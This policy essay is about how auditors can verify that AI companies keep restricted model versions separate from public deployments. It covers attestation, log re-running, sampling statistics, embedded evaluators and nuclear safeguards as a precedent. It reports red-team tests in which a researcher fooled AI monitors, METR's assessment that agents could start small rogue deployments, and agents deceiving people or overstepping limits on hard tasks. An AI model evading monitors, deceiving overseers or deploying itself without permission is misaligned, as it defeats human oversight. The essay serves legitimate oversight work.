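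*DiFR* also describes the rank-based uniformity test, an alternative for providers that don't share seeds. The auditor gets one answer from the service and typically 100 from a local copy of the model, then checks how highly the local copy ranks the tokens in the service's answer. If the service is running the same model, these ranks should be evenly spread.

If 1% of requests go to another version, re-running reduces the number of requests the auditor needs from 490,000 to 300, because each one gets its own check. A random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of those requests, since 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95. This works only if the other version gives noticeably different answers. If one unaltered request in a thousand failed to match, the sample would produce 0.3 false alarms on average, few enough for the auditor to investigate each one by hand.

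Re-running a sample of requests takes very little computing power, since each re-run uses about as much as the original request. The method doesn't limit the model's size, because the checking machine does the same work as the server did. It is harder to find a machine that both sides trust with the weights. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calls this "a tall order" between rival countries. It should be easier between a company and its auditor, who could use an isolated machine on the company's premises and control the software on it.

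The auditor also depends on the log being complete. A sensible precaution is to send some requests from ordinary accounts and later look for them in the log, since a missing request means the log has a gap. The auditor can do this without reading customers' private conversations. For models that use tools, the log must include what each tool returned, because a website may have changed by the time of the re-run.

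### Hardware attestation

With hardware attestation, a chip vouches for the software that a server is running. The server works inside a secure enclave, a protected environment that encrypts its memory so that even the owner of the machine can't read it. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe the process in detail:

1. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, from which the chip derives a key for signing messages. The manufacturer also publishes certificates, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.
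2. As the server starts, each layer of software hashes the next layer before handing control to it.
3. The auditor sends a new random number. The chip signs a report that contains this number and all the hashes, so the company can't reuse an old report.
4. The auditor compares the hashes with the expected ones. If the software's source code is public, anyone can rebuild it and calculate what the hashes should be.

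This proves which software started on that machine. To link it to an evaluation, the signed report must also cover the configuration's identifier from the company's manifest. Scher and Thiergart suggest checking that the code and weights in the enclave are the same during evaluation and deployment. According to Ristea and Mavroudis, the enclave can also sign every answer, which lets a customer confirm that an answer came from the evaluated configuration. Without signed answers, the auditor knows only that some server is running the right model, and customers' requests may be going to a different model.

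Comparing hashes has no 5% false-alarm rate, because two hashes either match or they don't. But every update changes the hash, even a harmless one, so the auditor has to approve new values regularly. The guarantee can fail if someone extracts a chip's key or finds a bug in the approved software. Researchers have broken into earlier kinds of enclave, for example by inferring secrets from a chip's physical behaviour. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing AI chips could withstand a well-resourced state.

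Attestation also requires trusting the chip's manufacturer. Trask and colleagues argue that the cloud company and the manufacturer would have to collude to defeat it. This is reassuring when the two are separate companies with different interests, but much less so when a developer runs its models on chips it designed itself. An independent party would have to vouch for those chips.

Trask and colleagues cite a 2023 source for a slowdown of less than 5% from confidential computing. The slowdown probably depends on the workload, because the main bottleneck is encrypting data as it moves between the main processor and the AI chip, according to the survey *LLMs in Cloud* (2026). The survey describes tests on Llama 2 models with up to 70 billion parameters, the largest published size among these results. Google has run one of its own commercial models in an enclave but has not published that model's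 size.

### The OpenMined trial and its successor

In 2024, OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, tested a secure enclave with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). They hoped to run an evaluation without showing the developer the test questions or the evaluator the model's weights. Outside evaluators often want to keep their questions secret so that the developer can't train on them, and the developer wants to protect its weights.

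*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the evaluation. Each organisation provided a fake version of its material, which a researcher used to write the evaluation code. Both organisations reviewed and approved the code, and could check the enclave's signed report. They then sent the real material to the enclave through encrypted connections. The enclave ran the approved code, sent the results to the researcher and shut down.

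None of the material was secret. GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, stood in for Anthropic's model, and the questions were five rows from a public biology dataset. The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and agreeing on what to run took far longer.

Beers and Toner (2025) concluded in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* that the basic research problems had been solved but significant engineering remained. This may have been a little optimistic, since the trial's organisers listed the risk of information leaking between connected chips as a problem researchers still had to study. But a second trial supports Beers and Toner's general view.

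In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced the first double-blind evaluations to use private material. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reports that the evaluators could not see the weights of a Gemini Flash-Lite model and Google could not see their prompts. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), an auditing non-profit, used unreleased prompts from the benchmark organisation MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the 2024 trial did not reach this milestone because it used only public material.

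The new system also lets each side hide some of its code. A developer can hide parts of the code that runs its model, and the enclave ensures that those parts use only approved operations that can't send data out. In 2024, the researcher could see the model's entire design, which a company like Anthropic would not accept for its newest model.

Google owned both the model and the cloud service in the second trial, so the evaluators had to trust that the chip manufacturers would not help Google cheat. Both trials were also meant to protect secrets during a test, not to check separation, and their signed reports covered the enclave only while the test ran. Nobody checked whether Google's customers were getting the tested model afterwards.

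### What attestation needs at frontier scale

This check would work on a public service only if the developer ran the evaluation and the service with the same attested configuration. Every server that answers customers would need suitable chips, and the developer would need a system for managing all their keys. Ristea and Mavroudis say that no such system yet exists for AI at commercial scale.

The largest models also run on many chips at once. *Attestable Audits* (June 2025) noted that enclaves on Nvidia's H100 chips did not support using several chips together. Even where newer hardware allows it, the chips have to exchange data constantly, and an observer might learn something about the model from the timing. The organisers of the 2024 trial wanted better ways to schedule large jobs across many enclaves and to agree on who pays.

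A developer could introduce attestation first for trusted-access releases, which have fewer users and more dangerous capabilities than the public version. The public service could keep relying on output tests in the meantime. Attestation would still cover only the servers the developer chose to include, so it can't rule out an undeclared deployment elsewhere.

### Cryptographic proof of inference

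A cryptographic proof would remove the need to trust the chip. The provider first publishes a commitment to its weights, a short code that binds it to those weights without revealing them. With each answer, it sends a mathematical proof that those weights produced that answer from that request. This is called a zero-knowledge proof because the customer can check it without seeing the weights or learning anything else about them.

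Gao and colleagues describe the checking as perfectly accurate, so an auditor wouldn't need to worry about batches or sample sizes. But a proof that covers only the weights would still pass if the provider switched off a safety filter.

The main obstacle is the time it takes to produce the proofs. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that took 41 minutes for one prediction by MobileNet, an image-recognition model that they list as having 68 million parameters. Llama 3.1 70B is about a thousand times larger, and it repeats its calculation for every token it generates. Researchers have since built faster systems, including zkLLM, a 2024 system designed for language models. But a provider would still have to produce a proof for every answer it wanted to cover, so an auditor who needs results soon would do better to ask for attestation or re-run a sample of the logs.

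## Auditing the separation inside the company

An auditor has to examine the company's lists and logs and question its staff to find out who inside the company uses Heron 2 Test, and whether any engineer writes everyday code with it. An outsider can't learn this by sending prompts to a public service. Much of the method can come from financial auditing, where the auditor takes a claim the company has made, looks for evidence that could contradict it, and writes an opinion.

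| Step | Evidence to request | Signs of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Agree on the claim | Published promises, internal rules, statements to regulators | Wording such as "where appropriate"; silence about internal use |
| Fix independence and access | The contract, payments, the auditors' past jobs, a list of what the company may withhold | The company picks the samples or can veto publication |
| Check the inventory | Server and storage records, computing bills, contracts with cloud hosts | Servers with no owner; a retired version that still receives requests |
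| Sample grants and version changes | Every request, approval and end date; manifests and test results | Approvals dated after access began; the same purpose pasted into every request |
| Repeat controls | Test accounts, a dummy weight file, the record of alerts | Staff know about the test in advance; nobody answers an alert |
| Interview staff | A full staff directory, including contractors | Rehearsed answers; a workaround that everyone knows about |
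| Write the opinion | The company's corrections, its redactions, a statement signed by management | Pressure to soften a finding; redactions without reasons |

### Agreeing on a claim that could turn out false

"We keep our restricted models separate" is too vague to test. Heron 2's developer could instead claim that from January 1 to June 30, everyone who used a restricted version had prior approval for that task, and the public product ran only cleared configurations. An auditor would then know which records to check to find out whether either part is false.

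The two sides also have to decide in advance what counts as an exception. If a tester starts using a model on Monday and the approval arrives on Tuesday, that should count, because the tester used the model for a day without approval. An auditor who decides what counts after seeing the results will feel pressure to excuse exceptions.

A company can also follow a bad rule perfectly, such as one that lets managers approve their own requests. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends that auditors verify a company's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. It also recommends letting auditors set their own criteria, so that the company doesn't choose what it is judged on.

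The auditor will have to accept some facts on the company's word and should get them in writing. When METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's pilot risk report, it asked for assurances about the models the report was meant to cover, then followed up with written questions and staff interviews. A written assurance is weak evidence, but if it proves false, the company will find it much harder to excuse than a vague answer in a meeting.

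### How much assurance and access the audit needs

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, auditors depend heavily on information from the company and mostly reach conclusions about a single system. At the higher levels, they take less on trust and examine more of the organisation.

AAL-1 matches the best practice in AI as of January 2026, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as the minimum for frontier AI. AAL-2, their near-term goal for the leading companies, requires auditors to see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and look more broadly at risks across the company. They consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible. Only at AAL-4 could an auditor rule out significant deception by the company.

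A separation audit needs at least AAL-2, because separation depends on staff, servers and approvals, and testing one model reveals little about those. AAL-2 should be enough to find expired approvals and misrouted traffic. A company determined to hide a deployment might still succeed, so an auditor at this level shouldn't claim to have ruled out fraud.

A different scale describes the access evaluators receive. The EU's Code of Practice requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't define the term. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) propose three levels of access, which they believe match the code's three standards.

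| Level | Access to the model | Information | Standard in the code | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: send requests and read answers | Minimal | "Best practice" | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Grey-box: some internals, such as token probabilities | Substantial | "The state of the art" | Large jumps in capability |
| AL3 | White-box: full access, including fine-tuning | Comprehensive | "More innovative" processes | Step changes in capability, or release decisions that depend on the result |

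A separation audit needs an unusual mix of these access levels. The auditor seldom has to fine-tune a model or study its internal activity, so AL1's black-box access is mostly enough if the auditor may also hash the weight files on the company's machines. But the auditor needs information as full as AL3's, including the configuration and safeguards of every deployment. Charnock and colleagues designed the levels for testing dangerous capabilities, so the contract for a separation audit should also explicitly list access records, usage logs and interviews.

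The time available also limits what an auditor can check. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research, a non-profit that tests models for deception, and the UK's AI Security Institute each had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. If an auditor spends 20 minutes on each access grant, 300 grants take 100 hours, or two and a half working weeks for one person, not counting time spent inspecting servers.

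### Independence, and limits on the auditor

An auditor who hopes for another contract next year has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships and observe a waiting period before moving between the industry and auditing, in either direction. Standard contract terms would make it harder for a company to shop around for a lenient auditor. They also want urgent research into ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

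The contract should let the auditor draw the samples, choose whom to interview, publish without the company's approval and disclose any refusal of access. In return, the company gets a chance to correct factual errors and ask for the removal of real secrets.

Companies have reasonable worries about giving outside auditors access. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack, and that someone who reviews several companies could carry one company's methods to another. Other industries deal with similar risks by giving auditors accounts that expire automatically, limiting them to the information they need, and having them read sensitive documents in a supervised room.

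Attackers also target auditors. METR disclosed that in 2026 attackers stole one of its keys for using public models and later probed its public-facing systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality for its information, from public to restricted within the organisation. A company should put the auditor's accounts on the same access list as everyone else's, with end dates, because leaving them off would itself count as an exception in the audit.

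### Checking that the inventory is complete

The auditor checks that every model in the inventory is on the servers and that every model on the servers is in the inventory. The second check matters more because it can find a forgotten version, which a sample drawn from the inventory can't include.

Computing bills help check the inventory because the people who maintain it usually don't write them. Suppose the bills show that the company's chips spent 50,000 hours serving models in June, but the logs for the listed versions cover only 48,500. The missing 1,500 hours equal about two chips running all month. An engineer's test or a broken log could account for them, but somebody has to explain the gap. Brundage and colleagues include the allocation of computing power among the records auditors should be able to see.

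This comparison can miss a reduced-refusal variant that twelve people use occasionally, because it needs very little computing power. The auditor should also search the storage systems for weight files, including small files that contain only changes to released weights, and read the rules that determine which servers can load them.

The auditor also has to check safeguards and monitoring on every surface. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) cites gaps in a company's monitoring of its deployments as one risk that testing the final model won't reveal. The auditor can start with the models running on the servers and look for each one in the monitoring records.

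### Sampling access grants and version changes

For each grant in the sample, the auditor checks that the request named a snapshot, a task and an end date, that someone outside the applicant's team approved it before access began, and that access ended on time. The auditor also checks that the logged use matches the approved task. A grant that fails any of these checks is an exception.

If a fraction *p* of all the grants on a long list are exceptions, the chance that *n* random picks include none of them is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

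*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)*

With 60 grants, *p* is 1 − 0.9513, or about 4.9%. If the true rate were any higher, a sample of 60 with no exceptions would occur less than one time in twenty. With 300 grants, *p* is about 1%. Dividing 3 by the sample size gives nearly the same answers.

| Grants in the sample | Upper bound with no exceptions | Upper bound with one exception |
|---|---|---|
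| 60 | 4.9% | 7.7% |
| 150 | 2.0% | 3.1% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |

The bound is slightly tighter for a short list. If the company has 200 grants and the auditor finds no exceptions in a sample of 60, the auditor can be 95% confident that the full list has at most eight exceptions, or 4%. If the list is very short, like the list of twelve testers for Heron 2 Test, the auditor should check every entry instead of sampling.

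These figures apply only to grants on the list the company supplied. Suppose the list has 212 grants, each for a different account, and a forgotten maintenance account lets 15 more accounts reach the restricted models. The auditor could check all 212 grants and find no exceptions, although 15 of the 227 accounts with access, or 6.6%, have no approval. A larger sample from that list wouldn't reveal them, so the inventory check has to come first and cover accounts as well as models.

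The same arithmetic applies to version changes. For each change, the auditor looks for a manifest, the test results the company's rules required, and an approval dated before the servers began using the new configuration. If the company made 900 changes in a year and the auditor finds no exceptions in a sample of 60, about 40 changes could still be uncleared. One of them could be as dangerous as Heron 2 Service. It is better to check every change to weights, filters and routing, sample the rest, and report the results for each group separately.

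The cause of an exception often matters more than the exception rate. If a tester kept access for two extra weeks because someone overlooked one request, the problem may be small. If a script has not been applying end dates, every grant it handled is suspect, and the auditor should stop sampling and check them all.

Usage logs can be too long for people to read. The outside researchers who investigated the attack on Hugging Face had six days on site at OpenAI and delegated much of their analysis to AI agents, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They acknowledged that the agents had much worse judgement than human researchers. An auditor who uses agents this way should read a random sample of the entries the agents marked as normal and report how many the agents got wrong.

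### Repeating selected controls

Records show that a control exists and perhaps that it worked on ordinary days. To learn whether it would stop someone, the auditor has to try to get past it, without telling the staff who run it when the test will happen. The auditor can request a restricted version without an approval, try to approve their own request, or try to copy a dummy file that looks like model weights from the restricted servers to a shared cluster. The auditor can also try to reach the internet from inside a test environment, recalculate the manifest on several servers, and time how long the officer on duty takes to stop a job.

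Tests like these have found problems that documents didn't reveal. In early 2026, a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI agent. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. METR thinks the models of the time would have found defeating them very hard, because the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. The result does show a weakness to human insiders, who can plan on paper.

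METR and Redwood Research, with one researcher each, found the flaws in OpenAI's monitoring through a similar exercise from July 21 to August 11. CNA reports that both researchers worked under escort, on OpenAI devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that OpenAI could redact, and the researchers couldn't independently disclose those redactions. An audit contract should include a return visit so the auditor can repeat a failed test before anyone calls the problem solved.

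### Interviewing staff

Employees know about workarounds that are never logged. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that interviews help outsiders find their blind spots. Specific questions work best, so an auditor could ask an engineer what they did the last time the public model refused something they needed, or who still has access that they probably don't use.

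Infrastructure engineers, contractors and people who recently left the testing team are likely to be more useful to interview than the managers who wrote the rules. The auditor should draw names from the full directory, talk to people without their managers present, and check what they say against the logs. If three engineers mention a shared account, the auditor has a good lead but little evidence of how common the problem is.

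Employees may also be afraid to talk to auditors. thezvi warns that OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, ostensibly over how they shared information in an outside collaboration, could discourage others from speaking to assessors. A company that wants a useful audit should tell its staff in writing that they may answer the auditor's questions.

### Writing the opinion and its limits

Financial auditors can accept a claim (a clean opinion), accept it with stated exceptions (a qualified opinion), reject it (an adverse opinion), or decline to give an opinion because the evidence is insufficient (a disclaimer). AI auditors will probably need disclaimers often. If a company refuses to hand over its server records, an auditor can't confirm that the company's inventory is complete, and a clean opinion with a footnote would mislead readers.

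Outside reviewers have already publicly rejected a developer's argument. In May 2026, METR (2026) concluded that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. One reason was that Anthropic relied on a survey about model use that METR considered weak evidence because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR was judging the argument, so its conclusion doesn't imply that the risk was high. METR had seen a draft of Anthropic's internal review and received answers to more than two dozen questions, and it tried to mark where its conclusions relied on non-public evidence.

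Redactions also need outside review. When METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, it read the full version and assessed the redactions against four criteria (METR, 2026). Readers still couldn't see what Anthropic had removed, but a reviewer without a stake in the report had checked whether the removals were reasonable.

Brundage and colleagues want each audit report to give its scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. They also want it to state the assumptions it depends on and to lapse automatically when one of them fails, because an accurate conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days. An opinion for Heron might look like this:

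> The auditor examined restricted versions of Heron from January 1 to June 30. All twelve grants of access to Heron 2 Test met the company's rules. In a random sample of 60 of the 200 other grants, one tester kept access nine days too long. With 95% confidence, at most 13 of the 200 grants have a fault of this kind. The auditor searched all central storage and found no unlisted copies, but did not search employees' laptops. The claim about access holds except for the late removal. In every change the auditor examined, the public product ran only cleared configurations. This opinion does not rule out deliberate concealment, and it lapses if the company gives a new group of users access to a restricted version or replaces its serving software.

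### METR's review of four companies

The closest precedent for an audit across a whole company is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, and the assessment covers February 16 to March 16. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning, and non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one about all four.

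METR asked whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. Such a deployment would be unevaluated and missing from every inventory. METR used its own benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges (one was to hack METR's infrastructure), and information from the companies about monitoring and past incidents.

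It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but could not have made it highly robust. They were good at engineering but much weaker at stealth and strategy. According to METR's progress report, they could not have hidden a sizeable deployment from a company actively looking for it, or kept one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

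The evidence on motive was mixed. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish or appear to finish. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months. The July attack on Hugging Face does not neatly fit METR's definition of a rogue deployment, because the agents were running in a test that OpenAI had started. But OpenAI's slow response to the early warnings suggests that METR's condition about an *active* search is important. An auditor therefore needs to check both whether alerts arrive and how staff respond to them.

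The companies could not veto METR's public report, and METR sent them a draft a week before publication only as a courtesy. But any company could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its non-public information. This is a bad term for an audit because readers would never learn that the company had withdrawn. METR also mentioned redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions, and it admits that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, partly to preserve its working relationships.

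These improved publication rights hadn't become standard. In June, OpenAI's communications and legal teams still had to approve METR's post about its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, as METR (2026) disclosed in the post.

### The embedded evaluators of autumn 2026

In September, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture on September 18 and gave METR access in October. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, covers work with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

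| Company and evaluator | Scope | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: METR | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six people; METR publishes without approval, subject to narrow redactions |
| Anthropic: Accenture | Attacks on models, alignment, safeguards and safety commitments | Access comparable to an employee's; some details still open in September |
| OpenAI: Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert control, and whether their reasoning would reveal it | Six people for four months; two public reports, subject to redactions |
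| OpenAI: METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | METR sets priorities within that run; the scope of a second review, on monitoring, is not yet agreed |
| OpenAI: Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027; no public results about internal-only models |
| OpenAI: Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

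METR has better terms at Anthropic than any other evaluator. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR's staff have company hardware, office space and tools broadly comparable to what Anthropic's own risk assessors have. Anthropic can redact only certain categories of information, such as customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, METR can publicly describe the redactions and dispute them, and Anthropic encourages employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, does narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

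Apollo's terms at OpenAI are tighter. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that access covers only agreed claims, models and periods, and that OpenAI can withhold information for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons, but not merely because it is unfavourable. According to thezvi, Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can disclose that OpenAI has declined to confirm something. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the freedom to explain such limits an essential part of the agreement.

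### Who pays the evaluators

Anthropic funds Accenture's work directly, and the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports Anthropic's view that in the long run the money should come from pooled or government sources. METR planned to pay for its own work at Anthropic, and it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. According to METR's *Featured Research*, it accepts no compensation for evaluations, although AI companies give it free access and usage.

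David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replied that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, which addresses payment but not personal ties. Disclosure and waiting periods would address those ties better, and OpenAI's protocols for its own assessors include both.

More than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter on September 18 that set minimum conditions for evaluators. Evaluators should not be owned or governed by frontier AI companies, do other significant business with them, or accept payment that depends on what they find. An ordinary fee would meet the last condition. Accenture may have more trouble with the condition on other business, because it helps companies and governments deploy AI. It should disclose how much of that work involves Anthropic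 or its competitors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets a similar standard, under which evaluators hold no equity in the company they evaluate.

Goodfire's position is the least clear. thezvi cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down. He thinks Goodfire's work for OpenAI looks a lot like contracting. The work may well be valuable, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, so it is closer to consulting than to an audit.

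### The criticisms, and the companies' replies

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier AI company. Anthropic compared its arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Krell replies that those banks get whole teams, with rotating staff and processes that have been examined for decades. He is right that six people can't review everything, but they could do a narrow audit well. They could check a few hundred access grants in a few days.

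Critics of OpenAI's programme object mostly to its restrictions. Mother Jones reports that in many cases OpenAI approves the individual assessors and can choose which staff they speak to. Von Arx points out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This rule seriously weakens interviews as evidence, because an employee with bad news about a project may not be approved and may not want the company to know they contacted an assessor.

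OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen these relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said that OpenAI was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive research tools and models. The reply is partly fair, because OpenAI is voluntarily letting outsiders examine training data and unreleased checkpoints. But Sam Altman had promised "employee-like access", and assessors have to ask before speaking to anyone not on the list, which OpenAI's own employees presumably don't have to do.

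### Whether any of them tests separation

None of the announced scopes includes a test of whether a company keeps its evaluated and unevaluated models apart. At OpenAI, Apollo's comes closest, because Apollo will examine whether models have tried to subvert control during internal use. But Apollo is studying the models' behaviour and won't necessarily learn whether the right people had access to the right versions. METR's second review could cover whether monitoring reaches every deployment, depending on what the two sides agree. thezvi observes that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

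Anthropic's arrangements give evaluators more scope. METR can assess the company's safety practices, and ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* quotes Anthropic as intending embedded evaluators to verify that a company "is keeping its safety commitments". If Anthropic's commitments include limits on who may use its reduced-refusal variants, either METR or the embedded evaluators could check whether the company keeps to those limits.

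METR is better placed to do this, since it covers its own costs and can publish without permission. It would have to take on a role it has avoided. In an older post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR stated that it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything. It could start by asking Anthropic for a complete list of the people and agents with access to reduced-refusal variants and comparing that list with the server permissions.

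## What separation checks cannot show about software

If METR got that list and every name on it matched a server permission, METR would have confirmed the declared access. It still wouldn't know whether somebody had copied a variant to an unlisted machine, or whether the permissions changed the next morning. A more thorough auditor could reduce these doubts but not remove them, because software is easy to copy and alter.

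Nuclear inspectors do the most similar job. They check that material in civilian facilities stays out of weapons, including in some countries that have nuclear weapons as well as power stations. They have more than fifty years of successes and failures to learn from.

### How inspectors account for nuclear material

Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes the basic method. Each country declares how much nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) then measure the material, check the layout of the buildings and keep the sites under surveillance. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports that in 2025 the agency carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and verified more than 24,000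 seals, which show whether anyone has opened a container since the last visit.

The bookkeeping produces a figure called material unaccounted for:

*unaccounted for = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock*

Suppose a plant starts the year with 200 kg of plutonium, receives 5,000 kg and ships 4,950 kg. It should have 250 kg left, but inspectors measure 244 kg. The missing 6 kg could be a measurement error, because if the plant's measurements are accurate to 0.5% of what it receives, the error could be as large as 25 kg. The IAEA assumes that about 8 kg of plutonium could be enough for one bomb, so enough for three could go missing without inspectors being able to tell from the accounts alone. Cameras and seals help them detect such losses.

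Inspectors can do this sum only because a stolen kilogram is no longer in the store.

### Deployments that nobody declared

The IAEA has a duty to verify that countries' declarations are correct and complete (IAEA, 2013). A declaration is correct if the listed material is where the country says it is, and complete if the country has left nothing out.

Completeness is much harder to check. The early inspection system concentrated on declared sites and, according to Baker, repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Iraq came close to building nuclear weapons while inspectors were visiting its declared facilities. The IAEA responded with years of reform, and in 1997 its board approved the model Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places. Baker finds no known major failure of the stronger system, although a successfully hidden site would still be unknown.

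The IAEA now words its conclusions according to what it could check. The table shows its conclusions for 2024 alongside claims an auditor might make about an AI company.

| Conclusion for 2024 | States | Similar claim about an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| All nuclear material remained in peaceful use | 75 | No restricted version ran outside its approved use, whether listed or not |
| Declared material remained in peaceful use | 92 | The listed versions stayed within their approved uses |
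| Items under safeguards remained in peaceful use | 3: India, Israel and Pakistan | The versions the company submitted stayed within their approved uses |
| Material in selected facilities remained in peaceful use or left safeguards under the rules | 5 recognised nuclear powers | The same, but the company may withdraw a version from the audit |
| No conclusion | 15 | The auditor gives no opinion |

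According to the Hiroshima Report's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS* (2024), even the IAEA's strongest safeguards conclusion means that the agency found no indication of diversion, misuse or undeclared activity, which is weaker than proof that none occurred.

An AI auditor who has checked a company's list against its servers can usually vouch only for the listed versions. The best way to find unlisted ones is to search storage and compare computing bills with usage logs, but this covers only the machines the auditor knows about. The company may not know about every deployment either. METR found that AI agents could plausibly start a small deployment without human knowledge, so an honest manager could sign an incomplete list.

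Baker notes that nuclear inspectors also receive tips from national intelligence agencies, which have spies and satellites. AI auditors lack this help, and a satellite photograph of a data centre doesn't show which version of a model is running inside.

### What India's separation plan required

Many AI companies now need to divide an operation they built as one, as India had to do with its nuclear programme. India's weapons programme grew out of its research on nuclear power. In July 2005, India agreed with the United States to separate the two in return for access to international nuclear trade. *Implementation of the India-United States Joint Statement of July 18, 2005* (Indian Ministry of External Affairs, 2006) sets out the plan.

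India offered 14 of its 22 thermal power reactors, including those under construction, for inspection by 2014. This would raise the inspected share of its thermal capacity from 19% to 65%. India kept out two fast breeder reactors, a type that can produce more plutonium than it uses. It also left out any facility in a larger "hub of strategic significance", even if the facility did no military work. India alone would decide which future reactors counted as civilian.

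The plan offered inspections of a reprocessing plant at Tarapur in "campaign" mode, meaning that safeguards apply while the plant is handling inspected fuel. Between campaigns, it can handle other fuel. India's safeguards agreement with the IAEA took effect on May 11, 2009 (*Agreement between the Government of India and the International Atomic Energy Agency*, 2009).

Robertson and Carlson, in *The Three Overlapping Streams of India's Nuclear Power Programs*, identify three groups of facilities under India's separation plan: military, civilian with safeguards, and civilian without safeguards. People often assume the plan created only a civilian group and a military one. Robertson and Carlson warn that the relationships between the three groups are not transparent. Under certain provisions, some inspected facilities may contribute to India's uninspected stock of weapons-usable material. IPFM's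 *India's Prototype Fast Breeder Reactor reaches criticality* (2026) reports that the larger breeder reactor, a possible new source of uninspected plutonium, started a sustained chain reaction in April 2026.

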